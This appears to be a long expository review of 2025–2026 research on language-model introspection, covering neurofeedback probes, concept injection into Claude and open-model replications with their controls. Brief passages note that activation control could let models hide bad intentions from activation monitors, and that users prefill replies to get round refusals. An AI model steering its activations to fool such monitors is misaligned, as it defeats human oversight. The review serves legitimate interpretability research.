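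Singh and colleagues asked whether the task required any monitoring. The labels came from the model's activations, which depended on the sentence, so a reader who noticed that the sentences labelled 1 described kind acts could label the next one without knowing anything about the model. To remove this clue, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. This made the probe's direction arbitrary, though the model's activations still determined every label. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the more common label.

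For the principal components, they trained classifiers on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. Each classifier received only the average embedding for the whole sentence, which discards word order. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the model. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B.

These controls show that a model could have succeeded without privileged access, but not that it did. A model that fails on an arbitrary direction might still be able to report its activations along meaningful ones. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task might require privileged access. Li and colleagues do not claim that their method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They value it because it lets researchers choose exactly which internal quantity to ask about.

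### Paris or New York

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose a quantity that seems harder to guess from the text. They told a model, for example, that according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* the capital of France is New York, and then asked it for the capital of France. While the model reasoned in writing before answering, representations of "Paris" and "New York" competed in its activations. The researchers call these representations beliefs.

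To measure a belief's strength, they copied the activations from one layer at one token into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Paris, the copied activations counted as encoding Paris. Belief Dominance is the share of layer-and-token combinations that encode the belief. With 20 layers and 100 tokens there are 2,000 combinations, and if 900 of them produce "Paris", the dominance of Paris is 0.45.

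The researchers sorted these values into low, middle and high. They showed the model 30 labelled questions and asked it to predict the labels of other questions, without explaining what the labels meant. Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the same labels using only the input embeddings of two names in the prompt, such as "France" and the false answer.

| Model and belief | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
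|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers exploit simple properties such as how common a name is, since models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. The classifiers had one advantage because they trained on 450 questions, while the models had only 30 examples. The comparison shows that the names carry enough information to predict the labels this well, but not that 30 examples are enough to learn to do so.

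In another experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, Llama and Gemma each predicted both their own labels and the other's, on questions where the labels differed. Each was better at predicting its own. A rule based on the text that worked equally well for both models would not produce this pattern. But Llama and Gemma are unrelated, and without a near copy for comparison, each model's greater similarity to itself could explain the advantage here too. A model might also predict that it has a weak belief about a name because it finds the name unfamiliar. That prediction would use a fact about the model without requiring it to monitor its beliefs.

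In the other experiment, they added activations that encoded the false answer while Gemma processed the question, leaving the text unchanged. Gemma then predicted high dominance for the false answer on 47% of questions, up from 17%. Adding an unrelated belief had little effect. This shows that the prediction depends on the activations, but Singh and colleagues object that this would be true even if Gemma were only computing something about the two names, because adding "New York" to the activations would change the input to that computation. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that confirming a separate monitoring process would require studying the mechanism.

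### Changing the score without changing the text

Neurofeedback patients try to change their scores as well as report them, and Li and colleagues asked models to do the same. In one version, a model wrote a new sentence to match a given label, and its activations shifted in the requested direction. In the other, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could not choose its words. Its activations still shifted, but much less. If models can do this, they might be able to hide bad intentions from monitors that read their activations.

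Aoki and colleagues point out that a model can match a "moral" label by writing about a kind act, without access to its activations. Giving the model a sentence written by someone else doesn't fully solve the problem. After seeing dozens of examples and an instruction to imitate the moral ones, the model may already be preparing to write something moral, and its activations may reflect that preparation while it processes the supplied sentence.

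They therefore designed a task to meet their strict standard of privileged access, which required that nobody could recover the target from the text. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it received a score from 0 to 100 and tried to raise it, without being told what the score measured. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. Some sessions rewarded activations on one side of the probe's scale, such as positive sentiment, others rewarded the opposite side, and others gave random scores.

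On the sentiment task, the probe's readings drifted upwards in all three kinds of session. The researchers then compared sessions with opposite rewards across four Llama and Qwen models, three datasets, five layers and two measures (the probe's reading and the model's own verdict on the sentence). After correction for the number of tests, 45 of the 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the rewarded direction, too many to put down to chance. But the differences were all less than half a standard deviation on the probe measure, and similarly small for the verdicts. They were also unevenly spread across the models, with Qwen3-8B accounting for 19 of the 45 and Qwen3-32B for only six. Aoki and colleagues concluded that the models had no reliable control over their privileged representations.

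Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations with newer models in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They used 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. Models had 20 turns to raise or lower a score by writing sentences. In some sessions, the score came from the activations of the model writing the sentences, and in others from a different model that processed the same sentences.

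Gemma-4-31B moved its own activation scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own scores by 11. To test whether this required self-access, the researchers assumed that one model's effect on another's scores was the sum of an average effect, the first model's skill as a writer and the second model's susceptibility. For example, if the average effect is 4 points, the writer is 8 points better than average and the other model is 2 points easier to move than average, the predicted effect is 14 points. They estimated these quantities from pairs of different models and used them to predict each model's effect on itself. No model did significantly better than predicted. Even when the scores are obscure, a model that writes well can learn from the feedback which sentences move them, whether the activations are its own or another model's.

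In a second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply in each of 30 turns. They subtracted the changes that occurred with random scores, then compared sessions in which the model was told to raise the score with sessions in which it was told to lower it. Seven of ten models, including Qwen3-32B, showed no control. Qwen3.5-27B had the widest gap between raising and lowering, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.4.

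The models didn't choose any of the sentences, so choosing better ones can't explain these gaps. The feedback must have changed how the models processed the same words, although the researchers can't rule out that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise its score than when it is trying to lower it. They don't know how the scores produce the change, and they don't call it introspection. Telling the two Qwen models how the score was calculated didn't change the size of the effect.

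## Injecting concepts into Claude and asking what it notices

In the neurofeedback experiments, a model's activations depended on a sentence that anyone could read, so an observer could often guess the score. Lindsey removed this shortcut by changing the activations but not the text, a technique he calls concept injection. Suppose he adds a pattern that stands for bread to Claude's activations while Claude processes an unrelated prompt. An observer couldn't guess the concept from the prompt, but Lindsey knows what he added and can check Claude's report against it.

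### From a word to a vector

To find the pattern for a word, Lindsey gave Claude the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. These activations carry information about bread, but also much that any such request would produce, such as the fact that a reply is about to begin. To remove the common part, he subtracted the average activations for the same request with 100 other words:

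v = h(bread) − mean of h(w) over the 100 other words

The result, v, is the concept vector. He then added it to the activations at the same layer while Claude processed a different prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the injection strength, and Lindsey tried 1, 2, 4 and 8. If activations had only three numbers, and were (4, 1, 3) for bread and (3, 1, 1) on average, the concept vector would be the difference, (1, 0, 2). At strength 2, the injection would add (2, 0, 4) at every token it covered.

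In the prompt for the first experiment, a researcher tells Claude that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. He then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so ..." The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the reply, which counts as a success only if it meets four requirements:

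- It says that there is an injected thought.
- It correctly names the concept, or a close relative of it.
- It reports the thought before mentioning the concept.
- It is coherent.

The third requirement rules out trials in which Claude could have learned about the injection by reading its own words. In one trial with the concept "amphitheaters", Claude first denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. Anyone reading the response could have drawn the same conclusion, so the trial counted as a failure.

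### What Claude reported

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, on 50 words that included "dust", "secrecy" and "milk". He ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. When he injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 immediately said that it detected a thought and named Orion and the Big Dipper. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

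With 50 trials, a 20% rate is about ten successes, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best layer and strength after seeing the results also tends to inflate the figure. A model with no false positives in 100 trials could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 3%. But luck can't explain the gap between the two rates, especially since Claude also had to name the right concept without a list to choose from. The 20% understates how often Claude detected an injection, because it excludes trials on which Claude said yes but named the wrong concept, so it can't be used as the hit rate when calculating d′.

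The failures depended partly on the injection's strength, α. When α was too low, Claude usually reported nothing, perhaps because the change was too small to notice. Some concepts went unreported even at strengths that were sufficient for others. Sometimes Claude denied detecting anything in a reply that the injection had plainly affected. With "ocean", it said that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When α was too high, Claude wrote about the concept instead of answering the question. An injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at still higher strengths the text was often garbled.

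Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it also had some success with famous people, countries, concrete objects and verbs.

Apart from the two Opus 4 models, more capable models did not consistently do better. Some older models were reluctant to take part. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" variants, which share a model's pretraining but have post-training designed to minimise refusals. Some of these often claimed to detect thoughts that were not there. However, the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 had success rates well above their false positive rates, so a model's reluctance may hide some of its ability. Models with only pretraining had fairly high false positive rates, and none had a success rate above its false positive rate.

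### Lindsey's controls

A vector that made Claude more agreeable, or less sure of its answers, could change its answer from "no" to "yes" without any introspection. So Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the correct answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and "Are you a human?" Claude did not say yes any more often. This rules out a strong general bias towards yes, but a weaker one might still change an answer Claude is unsure of without making it claim to be human.

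The vector might also lead Claude to plan a reply about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey tested this by also telling Claude to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Claude could then bring up bread without claiming to detect it, yet its detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.

He next tried vectors that pointed in random directions, to find out whether any large disturbance would make the model report an injection. Opus 4.1 reported nothing until these were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the length that worked well for concepts. Even then, it reported an injection on only 9 of 100 trials. A mechanism that responded only to the size of the change would have produced more reports for these longer random vectors than for the concept vectors.

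But Claude may not have been responding to meaning either. Lindsey also injected the negatives of concept vectors, which point in the opposite direction and have no obvious meaning. At strength 4, Claude detected these about as well as the concept vectors. The words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern, and Lindsey suspects they were confabulations. Claude seems more sensitive to some directions than others, whether or not it can say what they represent.

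In all of these prompts, Lindsey told Claude about injection in advance. When the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative replies from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. In one, after "memories" was injected, Claude mentioned "different textures of remembering". The ability therefore depends heavily on the explanation in the prompt. A yes alone is weak evidence that Claude noticed a change, since it also said yes in 20% of replies without injection.

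### Telling an injected concept from a sentence

The concept vectors come from activations that Claude produces when it reads a word, so injecting one might make Claude process the prompt as if it contained that word. In his second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly." In one conversation he asked Claude what word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in another he asked it to repeat the sentence.

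A grader scored the first answer by choosing the closest match from a list of ten words, one of which was the injected concept, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to match the original. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and concepts and counted a pair as a success only if Claude passed both tests. All nine models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. For Opus 4.1, the most effective layer was the same as in the first experiment.

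Claude does not have to notice anything to pass, because the injection may just make the word more likely, as in Lindsey's "love" example. The experiment does show that the injection leaves the written sentence intact, and that the question determines whether Claude reports the sentence or the injected concept. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads, the units that fetch information from earlier tokens, retrieve the sentence and others retrieve the concept. He does not find this very surprising, because models constantly select information to suit the task. The result may depend on the exact prompt. In informal tests, the Opus models did much worse when he left out the words "Answer immediately."

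### Disowning a planted word

Users can sometimes write the start of Claude's reply, which is called prefilling. Some do this to get round its refusals, so developers train models to recognise out-of-character text and avoid continuing in the same way. In his third experiment, Lindsey investigates how Claude distinguishes prefilled text from its own.

He again asked Claude for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but he wrote Claude's answer himself. For example, the answer to a sentence about a crooked painting might be "bread". He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually said it was an accident.

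Claude could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer, which another model could also do. Or it could have compared "bread" with its activations from before the reply, which carry information about what it was going to say. To test which, Lindsey injected the concept of bread over the tokens of the sentence that came before the planted reply. The text was unchanged, but Claude became more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it invented reasons why bread had come to mind. One reason was so strange that Claude backed away from it, although Lindsey still counted that reply as accepting the word.

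He ran this test on 50 pairs of sentences and words and measured how much the injection reduced the share of replies in which Claude disowned the word. He compared the results with trials that had no injection or trials that injected an unrelated concept, whichever had the lower rate of disowning. The reduction was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other models showed some. Injecting the matching concept after the planted word, while Claude processed the question about it, had no similar effect. This suggests that Claude's answer depends on its state before the planted word.

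This does not prove that Claude consults a stored intention, because the injection may also change how Claude represents the sentence, making bread seem naturally associated with it. Lindsey checked that Claude could still repeat the sentence, but it might do so even if the sentence's associations had changed. Either way, Claude's answer depends on internal states that someone who read the same conversation would not have.

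Of the four experiments, this one comes closest to testing a useful kind of self-monitoring. The prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts, and checking words against earlier plans would help a model reject words that someone else inserted into its response, or retract its own slips instead of building on them. Such a check could also develop in ordinary training, because estimating how likely a word was helps a model predict the words that follow. Lindsey suggests that the check could be performed by "concordance heads", attention heads that compare a word with what the model had been about to say. Detecting injected vectors has no such obvious use, since models never encounter them in training.

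It is easy to make the check give the wrong result, however. When that happens, the user gets a wrong answer with a plausible reason attached, as Nisbett and Wilson did from their shoppers. The most effective layer for injection in Opus 4.1 was slightly over halfway through the model. Injections at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that several mechanisms are probably involved, so success at one kind of self-report may be weak evidence of success at another.

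### Holding a concept in mind

The fourth experiment tests control over activations. Lindsey told Claude to write a particular sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while doing so. In other trials, he told it *not* to think about aquariums. He then measured the cosine similarity between Claude's activations during the sentence and the concept vector for aquariums:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

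This is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As a baseline, he used the similarity to concept vectors for other words.

All nine models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. In most of them, the representation was above the baseline even when they were told not to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums, or threatening a punishment, had nearly the same effect as the direct instructions. The difference was much smaller or absent when the prompt contained a remark such as "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", so positive or negative wording alone does not explain the difference.

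Here the older models usually showed the larger difference between the two instructions. But in the Claude 3 models, the representation stayed above the baseline in the final layer, where it could affect the next word. In Opus 4.1, it had faded by that layer, so the model could represent aquariums without becoming more likely to mention them.

Lindsey acknowledges that Claude may not need introspection to do any of this. Attention could carry the word from the instruction to later tokens, and more strongly when the instruction marks it as important. The activations might also reflect preparation to write about the word, which is the weakness Aoki and colleagues found in the neurofeedback experiments. Lindsey tried to reduce this problem by telling Claude to write nothing but the sentence.

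### Lindsey's caveats

Models never undergo concept injection in training or ordinary use, and Lindsey says it is unclear how his results apply to more natural conditions. He used only one or a few prompts in each experiment, and his vectors may have meanings other than the ones he intended. The Claude models also differ in too many ways for him to tell why some did better.

The experimenter can verify only a small part of what Claude says. In one early example, he made a vector by subtracting activations on ordinary text from activations on text in capital letters. Claude said it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, which was correct. It also called the thought "overly intense", and in other trials it described emotional reactions. Nothing in the experiment shows that these descriptions match anything inside the model, and the prompt may have encouraged them.

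Lindsey also has no direct evidence of a metacognitive representation, which his definition of introspection requires. Claude only needs to detect that something doesn't fit the context to answer "yes". He suggests that an anomaly detector might be enough, perhaps one that works only along certain directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later paper on how detection happens, describes his result as suggesting "some form of metacognitive awareness".

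### Newer Claude models

Anthropic returned to these questions in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how small changes to the activations at each layer affect what the model says, immediately or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. For each token in the model's vocabulary, this gave them a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token at some point.

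They then adapted Lindsey's first experiment. They wrote the start of Claude's reply, in which it claimed to have detected an injected thought, and let Claude name the thought. With no injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected the direction for a word such as "lightning" while Claude processed the question, it named that word in 54% of trials at the best injection strength. This figure isn't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because Claude no longer had to detect the injection. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this test without mentioning the prefilled claim, which makes it sound like a test of detection.

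The new method does help explain how Claude names a concept. The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's procedure and split each into two parts: a combination of up to 16 of the word directions, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. When both parts were scaled to the same size, the combination led Claude to name the concept nearly as often as a pure word direction did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. Some link between the word directions and speech is inevitable, because the researchers chose them for their effect on what the model says, but the remainder could have contributed much more than it did.

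The researchers also repeated the test of mental control, using the word directions to read Sonnet 4.5's activations. They told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The activations indicated "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. Neither number appeared in the text, so attention can't have copied them from the instruction. Control over single concepts was less impressive, since just mentioning a concept sometimes had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it.

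Two further results may be signs of unprompted self-monitoring. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, the concept nearly always appeared in its activations anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the same model before post-training. It never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The model may have detected its failure, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction itself could be the cause. Comparing these trials with successful ones would help distinguish the two explanations, but the model hardly ever succeeded.

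In the other test, they prefilled Sonnet 4.5's answer to a question about values with the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in its activations, much more than after a prefilled factual error. Yet Claude argued for the planted option in 88% of cases. Lindsey's models usually denied intending a planted word when he asked about it, but here an apparent internal objection had little visible effect on the reply.

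Only Anthropic can run these experiments on Claude, because outsiders have no access to its activations. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of work on concept injection, including his own tests of many models, and calls the results "fairly messy". He argues that other processes can explain much of the apparent introspection in models with public weights, so researchers inside AI companies now have to show that their own models are different.

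## Repeating concept injection in open models and testing rival explanations

Outsiders can't alter Claude's activations, but they can repeat Lindsey's first experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did so with two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others, and varied the layer and strength over more than 87,000 trials. Qwen claimed to detect an injected thought in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, and Llama in up to 31.7%. They named the right concept less often, Qwen in at most 13.9% of replies and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model ever claimed to detect an injected thought when nothing had been injected.

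There were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the actual false positive rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Lederman and Mahowald also dropped some injection strengths for Llama, partly because it seldom reported anything at those strengths, which inflates its detection rate. Even so, the gaps between the detection and false positive rates are too large to be due to chance. Injection clearly changes what these models say, but researchers disagree about why.

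### A push towards yes

Adding a vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. They injected a concept over one sentence, asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there, and compared its last layer's scores (logits) for "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96, so the probability of a yes was about 2%. The strongest injection at the earliest layer shifted this gap by 3.19 towards "YES".

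Then they made the same injections while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The scores moved 3.22 towards *yes*. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the factual and detection questions correlated at 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.01. At most of the later layers, injection moved both towards *no*. So in this model, the answer to the detection question gives no evidence that the model noticed the injection.

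Hahami and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest early injection before they apply this control. But they count a trial as correct if the scores move towards yes at all. A shift of 3.19 still leaves "NO" ahead, with a yes probability of about 32%. They acknowledge that introspection may appear only in larger models. They also found that Llama 8B could often tell which of ten sentences had received an injection, which a general push towards yes can't explain.

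In other models, the shifts on the two kinds of question match much less closely. *Introspection or entropy?*, an analysis of 14 open models from five families, subtracts the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The average difference was 0.013 logits, indistinguishable from zero, but the results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one model. The difference was +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, +3.27 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and about −2.8 for both OLMo-7B and Qwen-32B.

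The same analysis proposes that injection makes a model less sure of whatever it was going to answer, so the gap between "YES" and "NO" shrinks. To test this, it reverses the questions, asking the model either whether this was a control trial with no injection or whether the Earth is round. A push towards yes would make a model surer that the Earth is round, while a loss of confidence would move it towards no. Qwen-235B, Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B moved towards no on such obvious facts, but Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B moved towards yes. Sorting the results by the model's initial confidence on each question makes the pattern clearer. Large gaps tended to shrink, whether they favoured yes or no.

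The size of the starting gap also explains why Lindsey's control questions might not reveal a bias towards yes. Suppose an injection moves every question 3 logits towards yes. If "NO" leads by 10 logits, the probability of a yes rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which is too small a change to notice, but if "NO" leads by 1, the probability rises from 27% to 88%.

But the argument also undermines the subtraction. If injection shrinks large gaps more than small ones, a highly confident answer to a factual question will shift more than the answer to the detection question, and subtracting that larger shift could hide real detection. A shrinking gap alone also can't raise the probability of a yes above one half.

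Lederman and Mahowald wrote controls that are harder to dismiss, because they resemble the detection question but the correct answer is still no. For instance, they asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, the models said yes about as often as they did about themselves, which suggests a bias specific to this kind of prompt. Lederman and Mahowald therefore ran their later tests at layers and strengths where such answers were rare. Even at one of these settings, strength 6 at layer 30, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed, in 16.3% of coherent replies, that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

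At the layers they selected, claims of detecting an injected thought were more common than any of the false claims, and they conclude that the detection there is real. That seems reasonable, but the detection rate should be compared with the rate of false claims about hands and cows, not with the 0% rate in trials without an injection. Qwen's detection rate at layer 30, averaged over strengths, was 53.9%. A good part of that could come from the same readiness to agree that produced the false claims about hands.

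### Noticing something, but not what

A model may detect an injection without being able to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that Qwen and Llama detect something unusual and then guess the concept. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high for both models.

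If Qwen had partial access to the content, its mistakes should be near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. Other than "apple", the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, as expected if a model uses default words when it has no information about the concept. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word". That doesn't fully explain the apple guesses, because "apple" never got above 0.014% at any layer when the model read the detection question without an injection. Llama also guessed "apple", though it hardly ever says it when asked to name a word, and Lederman and Mahowald leave the question open.

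The models sometimes get the concept right because the injection continues while they write, making the word for the concept more likely. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage. Lindsey's first experiment has the same weakness. Claude had to report a thought before naming it, but that doesn't show that the name came from recognising the thought.

Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments to separate noticing from naming. In the original prompt, the model replies "Ok" to the researcher's explanation before the question. They replaced "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 points. Llama's largest gains were 9.3 points for naming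 and 7.8 for detection, so the evidence that the two abilities differ is weaker for Llama.

They next stopped the injection at the end of the researcher's question, so that Qwen wrote its reply without it. Qwen then mentioned the injected concept far less often, but detection didn't fall in the same way. This suggests that detecting an injection depends on something that happened while Qwen read the prompt, whereas naming the concept depends largely on the injection continuing during the reply. Timing supports this too, since the models needed fewer tokens to report an injection than to name the right concept, and wrong names came earlier than right ones. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the vector takes some time to override default guesses like "apple".

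*Introspection or entropy?* includes a test that doesn't ask the model to name the injected concept. In some trials, the test injects the vector for a concept, such as oceans, and asks whether the model detects a thought about oceans. In others, it asks about oceans but injects an unrelated concept, such as masquerades. A model that could identify the injected concept should say yes more readily when the question matches the injection. None of the 14 models did so to a statistically significant degree. The result fits Lederman and Mahowald's account, but it also fits the possibility that these models noticed nothing and injection merely disturbed their answers.

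Lederman and Mahowald compare their account to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people, in which people really do detect that something is off but invent an explanation of what it is. On their account, Lindsey's success rate reflects both the model's ability to notice that something is off and a side effect of the injection.

Requiring both at once may also explain a failed replication. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* used the same Llama model as Lederman and Mahowald and reports that none of its 400 trials met all four of Lindsey's requirements. Weak injections left the text coherent but didn't bring out the concept, and strong ones produced strings of "caps caps caps". The paper tentatively suggests that something in Anthropic's post-training gives Claude the ability.

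The repeat may instead have failed because of its settings. Its main trials used layer 84 of 126, to match the depth that worked best in Claude, and the follow-ups used layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results from Llama at layer 30. At layer 80, it named the right concept only 0.7% of the time, which would give about three successes in 400 trials. The failed repeat also used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model. It shows that Lindsey's settings don't carry over to Llama, but Llama may still be able to do the task.

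### Noticing any oddity

Singh and colleagues question what the models detect when they do detect something. In Lindsey's design, every trial has either an injection or nothing unusual, so "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that can detect only whether its state is unusual will therefore get a perfect score. Running more trials of the same kinds can't show whether a model detects the alteration itself or only an unusual state.

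They added trials in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept and nobody touches the activations.

| Trial | Did anyone alter the activations? | Is the model's state unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No |
| Injection | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt pushes the concept | No | Probably |

A model should answer yes on the new trials if it reacts to anything odd, but no if it monitors its activations for tampering. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when Singh and colleagues described both kinds of manipulation and asked the models to distinguish the two.

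This rules out fairly little. Singh and colleagues grant that Lindsey's design meets their condition of privileged access, since an injection changes something that only the model has access to. They say there is no evidence that models monitor their own hidden states, but they haven't shown that models don't. Even passing the harder test wouldn't prove that a model monitors its hidden states, because a simple mechanism that responds only to injections could also pass.

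It is also unclear whether introspection should require knowing where a state came from. A person with a tune in her head can be wrong about whether she heard it that morning or it came to her unprompted, and still be right about which tune it is. Similarly, a model might detect that a concept is unusually active but misidentify the cause. Its report would then be an unreliable sign of tampering, but it could still depend on an internal state.

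When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with an obviously out-of-place word like "Bread." and injected nothing, neither Qwen nor Llama ever claimed to detect an injected thought. So if these models have an anomaly detector, a strange line of text isn't enough to trigger it. This doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues, because a single odd word is a milder disturbance than a prompt designed to push a concept.

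### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

The explanations so far suggest that experiments overstate what models can do. The experiments might also understate it, if a model registers an injection and then denies it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a hidden signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design removes some of the problems with Lindsey's. They injected a concept only while Qwen processed an opening exchange whose words they had fixed in advance, then removed the vector and asked Qwen about injections. The fixed words could not reveal the injection, and the vector was no longer active when Qwen answered, so Qwen could detect the injection only from its activations during the opening exchange. The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", averaged over nine concepts, instead of collecting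 written answers.

With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of a yes from 0.2% to 0.3%, so anyone reading only Qwen's answers would have seen nothing but denials. Adding a document that explained how a model can draw on its earlier computations and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the probability to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. If we treat these as hit and false positive rates, d′ is about 2.15, compared with roughly 0.1 for the plain question.

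Across 24 combinations of question and document, giving Qwen accurate information about how introspection could work wasn't what mattered most. With the same document, Qwen scored 84% when the question falsely said that the researchers had retrained the model's weights, and 70% when the question truthfully described what they had done. These scores average the rates of correct answers on trials with and without an injection. Qwen also scored 84% when the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and the document was meaningless filler text. A poetic document made Qwen say yes 47% of the time with no injection, and less often with one.

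Results were also mixed in larger models. The explanatory document brought Qwen2.5-72B to 88.6%, but it reduced Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Prompts evidently have a large effect on whether a model reports an injection, and nobody can yet predict which prompts will help.

The evidence that the signal exists inside the model is stronger. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to each of Qwen's 64 layers. They injected the concept at layers 21 to 42, and a difference between injected and ordinary trials appeared around layer 48. When the model was given the explanatory document, the probability of a yes after an injection approached 100% near layer 60, which a loss of confidence alone can't explain. The probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

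Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in trials where their models denied any injection. At middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Injection lowered this ratio on factual questions whose answer is "no", so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain this result either.

vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the same team's account of an earlier version of the work, suggest several reasons why the signal might fade. Post-training may have taught the model to deny introspection, or it may have absorbed from its pretraining text the idea that AI assistants can't introspect. Late layers might also default to a cautious answer in unfamiliar situations. They suggest that the 20% detection rate in Claude may be a lower bound on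 what the model registers.

Their controls leave some room for doubt. Injection changed the probability of a yes by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers, but on such questions even a sizeable shift in the logits barely changes the probability, as the example above shows. On questions that Qwen tended to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions it moved more than on the question about injections. The largest shift on the question about injections was 39.1 points. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, so Qwen wasn't responding to just any disturbance.

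Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider their best evidence to be that Qwen can tell which concept they injected. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and used the logit lens to read its choice. To score the result, they calculated the mutual information between the injected concept X and the chosen concept Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

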